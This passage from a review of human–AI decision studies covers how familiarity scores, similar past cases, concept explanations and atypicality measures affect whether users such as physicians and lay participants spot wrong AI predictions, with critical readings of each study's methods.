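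These figures are an upper limit on the benefit, since no radiologists took part and some would fail to correct a flagged error. Stricter cut-offs would still miss some errors, because all five networks agreed with the AI on 138 of its 592 errors. Most of these were scans with very subtle bleeding or with features that closely resembled bleeding.

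## Scores that show how familiar an input is to the model

An alert appears only when a case passes a cut-off, so users cannot tell whether an unflagged case is typical or just missed the cut-off. A system could instead score every input for how familiar it is to the model and let users judge how much familiarity is enough. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park and colleagues, 2021) found that people said they would disregard health results with a low score of this kind. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) showed 418 people a similar score beside predictions about skin lesions. Everyone saw the score, so the experiment could not measure its effect.

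### A 0–100 score for health apps

Park and colleagues worked with publicly available neural networks for skin images, lung sounds and the movements of people with Parkinson's disease. They used the Mahalanobis distance and a second method, based on how a network's activations vary together, to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

Methods like these produce a raw number that means little to someone using a phone app, so the researchers converted it into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, scaled so that most familiar inputs score between 90 and 100. In an invented example, familiar images have distances of up to 20 and photographs of unrelated objects have distances of 150 or more. The formula 100 − distance ÷ 2 would score the familiar images 90–100 and the unrelated ones 25 or below. Such a conversion makes the number easier to read but keeps the inputs in the same order, so it does not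 help the system detect unusual ones.

The name "confidence score" can mislead, because the score describes only the input, not the model's confidence in its answer. A photograph that closely resembles the training data could score 95 even if the network gave "cancer" and "no cancer" equal probabilities. A score of 95 is normal for a familiar input and does not mean the result has a 95% chance of being right.

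For the user study, Park and colleagues recruited 192 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and wrote 24 hypothetical scenarios about results from health apps. They asked participants what they would do, for example, whether they would "go see a doctor". Participants were willing to base a medical decision on results with a high score and to disregard results with a low one.

These answers are stated intentions, because nobody had a worrying mole or had to decide whether to book an appointment. Participants could also guess from a low number labelled "confidence score" which answer the researchers hoped for. Hypothetical patients have no true diagnosis, so the study could not measure whether the results people disregarded were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and that they did not randomise the score. Other differences between the scenarios may therefore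 have affected the answers.

As in the tests of PCX, many of the foreign inputs in the technical tests were obvious, such as faces, everyday objects, ordinary sounds and recordings of walking. Detection was weak on skin images that differed only slightly from the training data, so many of these could get a reassuringly high score.

### Comparing an image with its neighbours, layer by layer

Ventura and colleagues took their predictions from SkinSplain (Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues, 2025), a web tool that shows people how a neural network classifies skin lesions. Its reliability score is based on deep k-nearest neighbours, a method that Papernot and McDaniel (2018) developed to check whether the training data support a prediction.

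Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, which serves as the network's internal representation of the image at that layer. The method stores these lists for every training image. For a new image, it finds the k training images with the most similar lists at each layer and looks at their labels. It then counts the neighbours, across all layers, that do not have a given label:

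disagreement with a label = number of neighbours, over all layers, with a different label

Suppose a network has three layers and sorts skin lesions into melanomas, which are cancerous, and ordinary moles. For one image, the method finds five neighbours per layer:

| Layer | Neighbours labelled "melanoma" | Neighbours labelled "mole" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |

The disagreement is 5 for "melanoma" and 10 for "mole". To find out whether these counts are unusual, the method uses a calibration set, a collection of labelled images that the network did not train on. It calculates how much each calibration image's neighbours disagree with that image's true label, and then compares:

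support for a label = calibration images with at least as much disagreement ÷ all calibration images

Suppose 12 of 100 calibration images have a disagreement of 5 or more, which gives "melanoma" 12% support, and one has a disagreement of 10 or more, which gives "mole" 1% support. The method predicts "melanoma" because it has more support.

Papernot and McDaniel derive two figures from this. Their confidence score, 99% here, is 100% minus the support for the runner-up label. Their credibility score, 12% here, is the support for the winning label. "Melanoma" is by far the better of the two labels, but the training data support it poorly.

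A credibility of 12% means that only 12% of calibration images had at least this much disagreement with their true label, not that the prediction has a 12% chance of being right. When Papernot and McDaniel grouped ordinary test images by score, accuracy followed the network's plain confidence more closely than it followed credibility. But plain confidence was above 80% for almost all of those images, so it did little to distinguish the harder ones.

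Credibility was more useful for foreign inputs. The researchers tested networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers, and the averages were:

| Training data | Foreign input | Credibility | Plain confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | photographs of animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
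| House numbers | house numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

The rotated digits are the more interesting test for a user, because people can still read a tilted 4 easily and might not expect a network to fail on it.

Because the method counts labels, its credibility score reflects how much an image's nearest neighbours agree, as well as how familiar the image is. An image far from all the training data could still get a high credibility if its nearest neighbours shared one label. A borderline lesion could get a low credibility because its neighbours include both moles and melanomas, even if the training data contained many lesions like it. A user might respond differently to these two cases, since a clearer photograph might fix an unfamiliar image but would not make a borderline lesion easier to classify.

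SkinSplain uses a variant of this method that scores how consistently the network processes an image from layer to layer. Katzke and colleagues say this score measures how closely the image matches the training data. They give no exact formula, so a reliability score of 11 out of 100 may not mean the same as a credibility of 11%.

### Fifteen skin lesions and five introductions

Ventura and colleagues ran their experiment online in October 2025 with adults in the United Kingdom. The predictions came from EfficientNetV2-S, an image classifier from 2021 that the SkinSplain team had trained further to distinguish melanomas from moles. For each of 15 lesions, participants saw:

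- a photograph of the lesion
- a melanoma score from 0 to 100, where higher values mean that melanoma is more likely
- a reliability score from 0 to 100
- a saliency map, together with an outline of the lesion drawn by an expert

Participants used sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy over the 15 cases earned a £1.50 bonus. The three ratings were highly correlated (0.87–0.93), so the researchers combined the first two into one measure of trust.

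Nobody had to diagnose a lesion or decide whether to follow the prediction, so the experiment measured trust calibration and not reliance.

Before the task, everyone learned the common warning signs of melanoma and practised with the display. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five introductions, which differed in the examples they included. The averages below come from their statistical model, before adjustment for participants' background.

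| Introduction | Average trust in predictions (0–100) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71 |
| One of each, plus the network's limitations | 73 |

The limitations message showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction and the other cues, even though the lesion was the same. Participants who saw the message scored 3.99 out of 5 on questions that checked whether they had understood it, compared with 3.40 for everyone else.

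Ventura and colleagues had expected this introduction to produce the best-calibrated trust. Its clearest effect was to raise participants' trust in the predictions, by about 6 points compared with those who saw no examples. Duan and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed physicians where a network was uncertain about spinal scans. People may take openness about weaknesses as a sign of a good system.

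However, the 6-point difference could reflect the examples, the limitations message or both, because the group without examples didn't see the message either. A fairer comparison is with participants who saw the same kinds of example but not the message. That difference was only 2 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

Whether higher trust counts as better calibration depends on the benchmark. The 6-point rise in average trust brings people closer to a benchmark above their ratings but takes them further from one below. Ventura and colleagues compared ratings with six measures of the system's performance, including its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases each participant saw. The group that learned about limitations differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The researchers call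 these differences inconsistent.

The introductions had even less effect on participants' trust in the system as a whole, which a 30-item questionnaire measured. Those differences were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how inclined people already were to trust such technology.

### Did the cases matter more than the introduction?

Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases. The sets differed in how often the network was right. The next table shows how much of the variation between participants the set explained, and how much more the introduction explained. Calibration here means the distance between a rating and a benchmark, averaged over the six benchmarks.

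| Measure | Rating: cases seen | Rating: introduction | Calibration: cases seen | Calibration: introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in predictions | 6.4% | 5.4% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% | 33.1% | 3.1% |
| Trust in the system | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.5% |

The cases explained about ten times as much of the variation in calibration as the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants noticed differences in prediction quality, and that hands-on experience mattered more than anything they learned beforehand.

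Much of this gap may come from the way calibration was calculated. Suppose every participant rated every prediction 70, and the network was right on 75% of the cases in one set and 55% in another. The ratings would be 5 points from the benchmark in the first set and 15 points in the second. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though no participant had noticed anything about the predictions.

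The results for trust in the system suggest that this happened. The cases had almost no effect on those ratings (0.2%) but explained 12.4% of the variation in their calibration. The ratings themselves are a better guide to what influenced people. For trust in predictions, the cases had only slightly more influence on the ratings than the introduction did (6.4% against 5.4%), and neither had much.

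Averaging over 15 cases also hides whether participants can tell correct predictions from wrong ones, which is the skill a familiarity score is meant to support. If the network is right on 70% of the cases, a participant who rates every prediction 70 is perfectly calibrated by this measure, and so is one who rates every correct prediction 100 and every wrong one 0.

### Experience without feedback

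Ventura and colleagues also expected calibration to improve as participants worked through the cases, but found no evidence that it did. Average trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or 3 points over the whole task, but the decline was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions. The researchers did not report how calibration itself changed over time because they could not estimate it reliably, so it remains unclear whether participants learned.

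Only the researchers had the correct diagnoses, so participants could judge a prediction only by the lesion and the scores. In other experiments, people see how often a model is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which the model's observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether people accepted its answers than its stated confidence did. A user of a skin app is closer to Ventura's participants, since most people never learn whether a mole they left alone was harmless.

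### When the two scores disagree

Ventura and colleagues deliberately included cases in which the cues conflicted. In one, the melanoma score was 98 and the reliability score was 11, but the saliency map overlapped the expert's outline by 90%, which suggested that the network had used the right part of the image.

The two scores can disagree because they measure different things. The melanoma score depends on which of two labels fits better, and a network with only those labels has to choose one even when neither fits well. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* notes that ordinary classifiers can give high probabilities to ambiguous or out-of-distribution images. The reliability score measures how well the training data support the choice. The worked example above showed the same kind of disagreement, with 99% confidence and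 12% credibility.

To combine the scores, a user has to understand that a low reliability score is not evidence against melanoma. It is a reason to give the melanoma score less weight, and the risk then depends more on everything else known about the lesion. In an invented example in which 15% of lesions are melanomas, the share of melanomas might be:

| | High reliability | Low reliability |
|---|---|---|
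| High melanoma score | 80% | 30% |
| Low melanoma score | 1% | 10% |

If a doctor should examine any lesion with more than a 5% chance of being a melanoma, someone with a high melanoma score should see one whatever the reliability score. Low reliability changes the decision only when the melanoma score is low, because the low score is then much less reassuring. Participants in Park's study said they would disregard results with a low familiarity score. That would be dangerous here if it led them to ignore a melanoma score of 98.

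Combining the two scores with simple arithmetic is also misleading. Averaging 98 and 11 gives 54.5, which looks like roughly even odds. Multiplying them as percentages gives about 11%, which amounts to counting every unreliable warning as a harmless mole. Neither result is the probability of a melanoma. Even 98 is not a probability, because SkinSplain calculates the melanoma score by spreading the network's raw output evenly over the scale.

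A saliency map that highlights the right place is weak evidence that the prediction is correct. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests on chest x-rays, the heatmap's position was a worse guide to errors than the network's confidence. A user might therefore trust a melanoma prediction too much because its score and saliency map agree.

A high reliability score can also be misleading, for the same reason that PCX can miss errors caused by watermarks. Katzke and colleagues cite earlier work in which surgical ink markings on the skin changed a network's predictions, because malignant lesions in the training data often had these marks. A harmless mole with ink around it could therefore get high scores for both melanoma and reliability.

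Users most need to know how often predictions with a particular pair of scores are correct. Neither Katzke and colleagues nor Ventura and colleagues report whether the network made more mistakes when reliability was low.

### What the public data could add

Ventura and colleagues released their data and suggested that others use it to study how conflicting cues affect trust. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such an analysis.

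The data could show whether people trusted predictions less when reliability was low. Each set of 15 lesions seems to include three with conflicting cues, since the researchers chose three others for their confidence and nine at random. Any one of the three cues could contradict the other two, so reliability probably did so in one lesion per set. That would give five such lesions, each rated by about 84 people.

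Even a clear drop in trust on those five lesions would not show that the reliability score caused it. The lesions may have looked strange or been poorly photographed, so participants might have doubted the predictions without seeing a score. A better experiment would show everyone the same lesion and melanoma score, and randomly assign each participant to see a reliability score of 11, a score of 90 or none. It would also ask whether the person with the lesion should see a doctor, because someone who understands a score of 11 should trust the prediction less and still say yes.

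## Prototypes, similar past cases and concepts shown beside a prediction

A system can also give users something to compare a case with, such as similar cases from the training data, a prototype of the predicted class or a list of the concepts the model detected, and leave them to notice that the case is unusual. PCX pairs such a comparison with a score for how unusual the prediction is, but most displays that researchers have tested with users offer only the comparison.

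Showing a similar past case beside a prediction does not tell the user how close such matches normally are. Every case has a most similar training case, even if it resembles nothing in the training data. Suppose a network classifies plants, and the training photograph closest to a new one lies at a distance of 9 in the network's internal representation. The user sees two plants that look somewhat alike. If only one training photograph in 100 is that far from its own nearest neighbour, the match is unusually poor. The user can't see this from the pictures, but a flag would show it.

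### Similar cases with known answers

Showing people similar cases where an AI failed can make them doubt it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they made decisions with help from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the rest judged which of five professions a biography described.

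Participants decided 16 cases alone and then saw the same cases again with the AI's predictions. For eight cases, they also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 10 of the 16, or 62.5%.

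| Accuracy | Incomes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature contributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People shown similar cases were more accurate on both tasks than either the AI alone or people working alone. The gain over working alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) and borderline for incomes (p = 0.07). Copying the correct answers to the similar cases would have made participants right on only 63% of incomes and 60% of biographies, so they did not achieve the gain that way.

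The two displays differed most when the AI was wrong. People were then less accurate with feature contributions than they had been alone, but about as accurate as before with similar cases.

That average conceals a sharp contrast. Chen and colleagues also counted how often the AI had misclassified the neighbours. Adding up their counts for both tasks gives these results:

| AI's prediction | AI's record on the two neighbours | Cases | People right alone | People right with AI and neighbours |
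|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | both right | 93 | 71% | 94% |
| Right | one right | 37 | 59% | 73% |
| Wrong | both right | 33 | 39% | 27% |
| Wrong | one right | 22 | 45% | 23% |
| Wrong | both wrong | 23 | 65% | 87% |

People corrected the AI reliably only when it had misclassified both neighbours. They noticed these failures easily, and one participant said the predictions were "completely off from the actual income". On the AI's other errors, they did worse than they had alone.

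Seeing one misclassified neighbour seems to have discouraged participants from accepting correct AI answers. When participants were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 21 of 27 cases if it had classified both neighbours correctly, but in only 5 of 15 if it had misclassified one. These groups are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which cases had a misclassified neighbour, so the cases may have differed in other ways too.

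Some participants learned from the neighbours what to look for. One correctly rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the biography, like those of both neighbours, who were professors, mentioned sophisticated art venues.

The participants were not typical users, since 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made them study the neighbours more closely. Their preferences were a poor predictor of what helped them, as seven of the 11 who preferred feature contributions did better with similar cases.

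### Overlaid heartbeats

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested similar cases as explanations with 11 physicians and three medical students. The participants classified recordings of single heartbeats as normal or as one of three irregular kinds, with help from a convolutional network that was right on 98.3% of test recordings.

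One display showed the network's probability for its answer and highlighted the parts of the recording that had most influenced that answer. Another showed the 50 most similar heartbeats from the training data, coloured by their correct class, and overlaid some of them. The overlaid heartbeats formed nearly a single line if they were similar and a tangle if they were not. A third version also let participants stretch or flatten the recording and see how the set of similar heartbeats changed.

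Participants saw 12 heartbeats with each display, and the prediction was wrong for four of them.

| Display | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Similar heartbeats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar heartbeats and editing | 67% | 50% |

When shown highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. Seven first leaned towards the correct class, then found reasons to accept the network's wrong answer. Participants shown similar heartbeats agreed with the network more often when it was right than when it was wrong. All 14 said they gave a prediction less weight when the overlaid heartbeats varied a lot, and they could often tell natural variation from a sign of a problem.

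The fall from 73% to 48% is based on 56 judgements per display, and the researchers report no significance test for it. Participants often responded to a wrong prediction by asking for more information about the patient instead of rejecting it, and this counted as not agreeing. The result is therefore evidence that participants were more cautious, not that they made more correct diagnoses. The wrong predictions may also not have been equally hard to spot, because the network's answer was the class with the highest probability in one display and the most common class among the neighbours in the others.

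### When similar cases make errors look right

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) found that similar cases could also increase over-reliance. In the study, 274 people, mostly students and online workers, identified the bird species in 12 photographs using a reference image for each species. They gave a first answer, saw an image classifier's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The classifier was right on seven of the 12 photographs.

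The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the suggestion alone or with one of three additions: highlights on the photograph, the two most similar training images, or those two images with highlights. Unlike Chen's participants, they did not see the correct answer for the similar images or how the AI had classified them.

| Display | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
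| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar birds | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar birds with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar birds switched to the AI's correct answers more often than those who saw highlights on the photograph, but they also kept fewer of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. Across the two displays with similar birds, RSR, the rate at which people kept those correct answers, was 1.0–24.6 percentage points lower than with the suggestion alone (95% confidence interval). People seem to have relied on the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and their final accuracy was about the same or slightly lower.

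The way the system chose the similar images may explain the result. It picked training images whose activations in the network's last convolutional layer were similar to the photograph's. If the network mistakes one species for another because of the shape of the beak, the system will tend to pick images of birds with the same misleading beak shape.

For 10 of the 12 photographs, both neighbours belonged to the species the AI suggested. Participants therefore usually saw two plausible matches, whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

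In a second task, participants had to guess the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the suggested bird species, people who saw neighbours identified it 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw highlights. Being better able to infer the AI's suggestion did not help them reject wrong suggestions in the main task.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports a similar effect on opinions. In two experiments, 349 participants in total judged a neural network's misclassifications to be more correct when they saw similar past cases. The effect occurred even though the task used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that most people can read without help.

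Casolin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on birds by Morrison and colleagues, in which experts were more easily misled than other participants when example images fitted the AI's wrong suggestion.

### Boxes and comparison images on chest x-rays

*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the largest of these experiments with physicians. Between April and September 2022, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, diagnose eight chest x-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six x-rays and wrong for two.

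Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supported the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a typical x-ray of the condition the AI had diagnosed, with a note that the AI had found the patient's x-ray similar to it.

| AI's advice | Physicians right with boxes | Physicians right with comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians made clearly better diagnoses with boxes than with comparison images when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, comparison images had a small advantage that was well within chance. Physicians also aligned with the AI's advice faster when they had boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong.

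Even if the small difference were real, comparison images would lead to fewer correct diagnoses overall unless the AI was wrong more than three quarters of the time. Every participant saw one of the two explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether either was better than showing the AI's diagnosis without an explanation.

Boxes may have helped mainly by showing physicians where to look, which a comparison image from another patient does not do. The gap between the two was widest for a broken rib. When the advice was right, 64% of physicians diagnosed it correctly with boxes and 46% with a comparison image.

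The comparison images were unlikely to work as a warning because each showed the condition the AI had named, with a note to physicians that it was a match. Physicians did not see how the patient's x-ray compared with x-rays of other conditions.

Weak matches may still have led radiologists to reject correct advice. The researchers paired high stated confidence with textbook examples and low stated confidence with subtler ones. Among radiologists who received correct advice, boxes had a clear advantage only when stated confidence was low. The subtler examples could explain this, but so could the low confidence figures.

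### Named concepts as evidence

Concepts give users a different kind of evidence to check. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. If the model lists a black wing but the wing is white, the user can see the mistake. In many such models, the user can correct the concept and get a new prediction. However, the list does not show whether the combination of concepts is typical of the predicted class.

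Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested these models with experts and lay people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model built on DenseNet121 predicted 22 concepts, including "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed seven of the ten photographs correctly.

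All the experts could change the concepts with sliders. Seven did, on 32 of the 120 images the group diagnosed. On the other 88, experts agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, almost 12 percentage points above its 70% accuracy. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of over-trust. On the images where experts changed concepts, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, which is closer to its accuracy.

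Changing the concepts may not have made experts more discerning. Experts chose when to use the sliders, and they may have used them mainly on predictions they already doubted. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also does not show that they accepted the right predictions.

The final diagnoses show little sign of a benefit. Experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who never did. The averages for agreement and accuracy imply that experts agreed with about 90% of the model's right diagnoses and roughly half of its wrong ones. The experts did not give a diagnosis before seeing the model's, so some of them may have made the same mistakes without it.

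After experts changed the concepts, their agreement with the model's last diagnosis was 65.6%, the same as with its first. Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose to 78.1%, but this figure counts agreement with any diagnosis the model gave along the way. With only two possible diagnoses, an expert who makes the model change its diagnosis will agree with one of its answers whatever they decide.

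Only 14 of the experts' 93 edits to the concepts changed the diagnosis, although the edits generally made the list of concepts more accurate. A wrong concept, even an obviously wrong one, was therefore not a reliable sign of a wrong diagnosis.

#### Lay people playing blackjack

The second study had 104 participants, mostly university students and staff, who played blackjack with advice from a VGG-11 image classifier. The concepts included the total value of the player's cards and whether the hand contained an ace. Furby and colleagues used two versions of the model. One recommended the best move 98.9% of the time. The other was trained on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design from those in the game, which made the game's aces and sevens out-of-distribution inputs. Its accuracy was 81.3%.

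| Model and display | Agreement with the model | Best move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, advice only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Accurate model, advice and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model, advice only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate model, advice and concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts raised agreement (p = 0.036) and accuracy (p = 0.042) in one-tailed tests that combined the two models. Since both models were usually right, the higher agreement could explain the gain in accuracy even if people got no better at recognising bad advice.

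Another 52 players could also change the concepts with sliders, and 23 of them did. The option brought no clear benefit. With the accurate model, players who had the sliders but no saliency maps chose the best move 84–87% of the time, depending on whether they used the sliders, compared with 91% for players who only saw the concepts. With the less accurate model, players who used the sliders chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't, but people who choose to use a slider may also pay more attention to the game. Across both models, the difference between players who used the sliders and those who didn't was not significant (p = 0.195).

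Players seemed able to find the model's mistakes. When it misread the cards, they made about two changes per hand throughout the session, while changes to correctly read hands became rarer. A wrong total is easy to notice because anyone can add up the cards, but judging whether a skin lesion is a "plaque" takes training, and even then the answer may not determine the diagnosis.

#### Attributes and prototypes together

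In the 2024 study *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, six radiologists judged whether 36 lung nodules, small growths visible on CT scans, were malignant. The predictions came from Proto-Caps, a neural network that also rates attributes such as roundness and edge sharpness. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the predicted malignancy. For another 12, they also saw the attribute scores. For the remaining 12, they saw the prediction, the scores and a prototype image for each attribute. Half of the predictions in each set were wrong.

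When the model was right, radiologists became more accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. When it was wrong, attribute scores made little difference, but radiologists were less accurate with prototypes. Their confidence in the wrong predictions also tended to rise with the amount of explanation.

The evidence is thin because there are only 36 answers to wrong predictions for each display, and each display used a different set of nodules, which may have differed in difficulty. The radiologists also saw flat images instead of the three-dimensional scans they were used to, and may have relied on the model more than they would at work.

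The prototypes could still have misled the radiologists for the same reason as the similar birds. For each attribute, Proto-Caps picks the stored example closest to the nodule. A radiologist who sees a sharp-edged nodule beside another sharp-edged nodule has a reason to believe the score for edges, but the pair does not show whether the nodule's combination of attributes is typical of benign nodules.

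Doctors may also trust an AI almost as much when its reasons differ from their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the skin features that clinicians named with those that an AI gave for the same images. When both reached the same diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI only slightly more if the features overlapped (correlation 0.087).

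### When a mismatch becomes a warning

Chen's and Casolin's experiments most likely had opposite results because only Chen's participants could see the AI's record on similar cases. Anyone can notice that the AI misclassified a similar case, but an unlabelled bird of the wrong species is hard to recognise as a mismatch because it mostly looks like the bird in the photograph.

Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which found no evidence that examples worked better than feature contributions. Wang and Yin had used only examples that the model classified correctly, so users never saw it fail on a similar case.

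Correct answers can also make up for a lack of knowledge. The five people who did worst alone in Chen's experiment were right 43.8% of the time without the AI and 52.5% with similar cases. Some of this gain may be chance, since people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to the average the next time. But novices plausibly benefit from seeing the AI's past mistakes, because recognising those mistakes takes no expertise.

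In the heartbeat study, only 2.7% of the training recordings showed supraventricular ectopic beats, a type of irregular heartbeat, so there were often few good neighbours to show for them. Despite their medical knowledge, participants found the poor matches confusing and did not realise that the network might have been trained on too few such beats. They understood the problem once the researchers explained it afterwards.

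Suresh and colleagues considered showing how far away each neighbour was, but decided against it, partly because a distance in the network's internal representation would mean nothing to a doctor. A sentence such as "Only 2% of heartbeats have neighbours this different" would avoid that problem by telling the doctor how unusual the distance is.

Even people who notice a mismatch may not blame the AI. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network guesses what people are drawing. When the network failed to recognize a drawing, some users saw other people's drawings of the object they had meant to draw, while others saw drawings of different objects that resembled theirs.

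Users who saw examples of the intended object felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Examples of rival objects did not always improve opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limitations. Perhaps users who compared their sketch with ordinary drawings concluded that the sketch was odd, while users who saw the rival objects wondered how the network could confuse them with what they had drawn. The study measured perceptions, not reliance, because users already knew what they had drawn.

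A doctor could likewise take an unusual case to mean that the patient is unusual rather than that the prediction is unreliable. An explicit flag can leave the same ambiguity unless it states that the AI is less reliable on such cases. The alerts about anomalous heatmaps were ambiguous in this way for one physician.

Another option is to have users judge how well a case matches the prototypes. Chen and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants rated this similarity. These participants over-relied on wrong predictions less than people who saw feature-based explanations. The rating task may have made them notice poor matches, but the prototypes could have helped without it.

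None of these experiments showed people the same comparison with and without a statement that the match was unusual. Chen's results suggest that such a statement would add little where the evidence is already plain. A system could automatically flag every prediction for which the AI had misclassified both neighbours. This flag would have marked 23 of the AI's 78 errors and none of its 130 correct predictions, but participants had already answered 20 of those 23 cases correctly. They were right on only 14 of the 55 errors that the flag would have missed.

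## Confidence scores, prediction sets and withheld predictions on unusual cases

A flag can also be redundant when the system already shows its confidence. One physician in Radensky and colleagues' study made this complaint about alerts for unusual x-rays. Other systems list several possible answers when confidence is low, or leave the decision to the user. An atypicality flag is worth adding only if it gives users information these simpler signals lack.

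### Atypical inputs with high confidence

In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue that models should report atypicality as well as confidence. They define the atypicality of an input x as follows, with the maximum over all classes y:

atypicality(x) = −max log P(x | y)

P(x | y) is the probability density of the input x among examples of class y. An input is atypical if it fits none of the classes well. To estimate the densities, the researchers fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's activations in the network's second-to-last layer. For a language model, they measure atypicality as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the prompt.

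An invented example with two classes shows how atypicality differs from confidence:

| Photograph | log P for "dog" | log P for "wolf" | Atypicality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | −120 | −190 | 120 | high |
| Dog that looks like a wolf | −121 | −122 | 121 | low |
| Toy dog | −300 | −380 | 300 | high |

As with the melanoma and reliability scores, one measure (confidence) depends on how far the best class is ahead of the others, and the other (atypicality) depends on how well that class fits the input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give a toy hog as an example of an atypical input with high confidence. Their origami hog was also atypical, but the model's low confidence was already a reason to doubt that prediction. A flag for atypical inputs could therefore be most useful in cases like the toy hog.

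The researchers tested whether confidence is less reliable on atypical inputs. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, its predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This is a property of the model, unlike trust calibration, which concerns the user. To measure it, they sorted predictions into ten confidence ranges and averaged the gaps:

calibration error = sum over ranges of (share of predictions × |accuracy − average confidence|)

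The next table compares the most typical fifth of test inputs with the most atypical fifth. The last two columns show the error on atypical inputs after two kinds of correction. Temperature scaling, the standard method, divides the model's raw scores by the same number for every input. The researchers' own method adjusts the correction according to how atypical each input is.

| Model and dataset | Typical | Atypical | Atypical, standard correction | Atypical, new correction |
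|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 2.9% | 8.4% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 0.7% | 37.1% | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 0.5% | 6.5% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

Even among predictions with similar confidence, the atypical ones were more overconfident. Accuracy also fell as predictions became more atypical. Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 88.7% accuracy on the most typical quarter of prompts and 75.6% on the most atypical quarter.

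Atypicality therefore adds information that confidence scores lack, but it may not be enough to change a user's decision. Suppose ResNet152's confidence were 8 percentage points too high on every highly atypical image. A prediction shown with 90% confidence would be right about 82% of the time, and most users should still accept it. If the gap were 37 points, as on CIFAR-100, the prediction would be right only 53% of the time, and a user might do better alone.

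A developer could also use atypicality to correct the confidence score instead of showing a flag. In three of the four rows, this correction reduced the error on atypical inputs more than the standard one did. A flag would add less beside a corrected score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test the flag or the corrected score with users.

### Whether people use confidence scores

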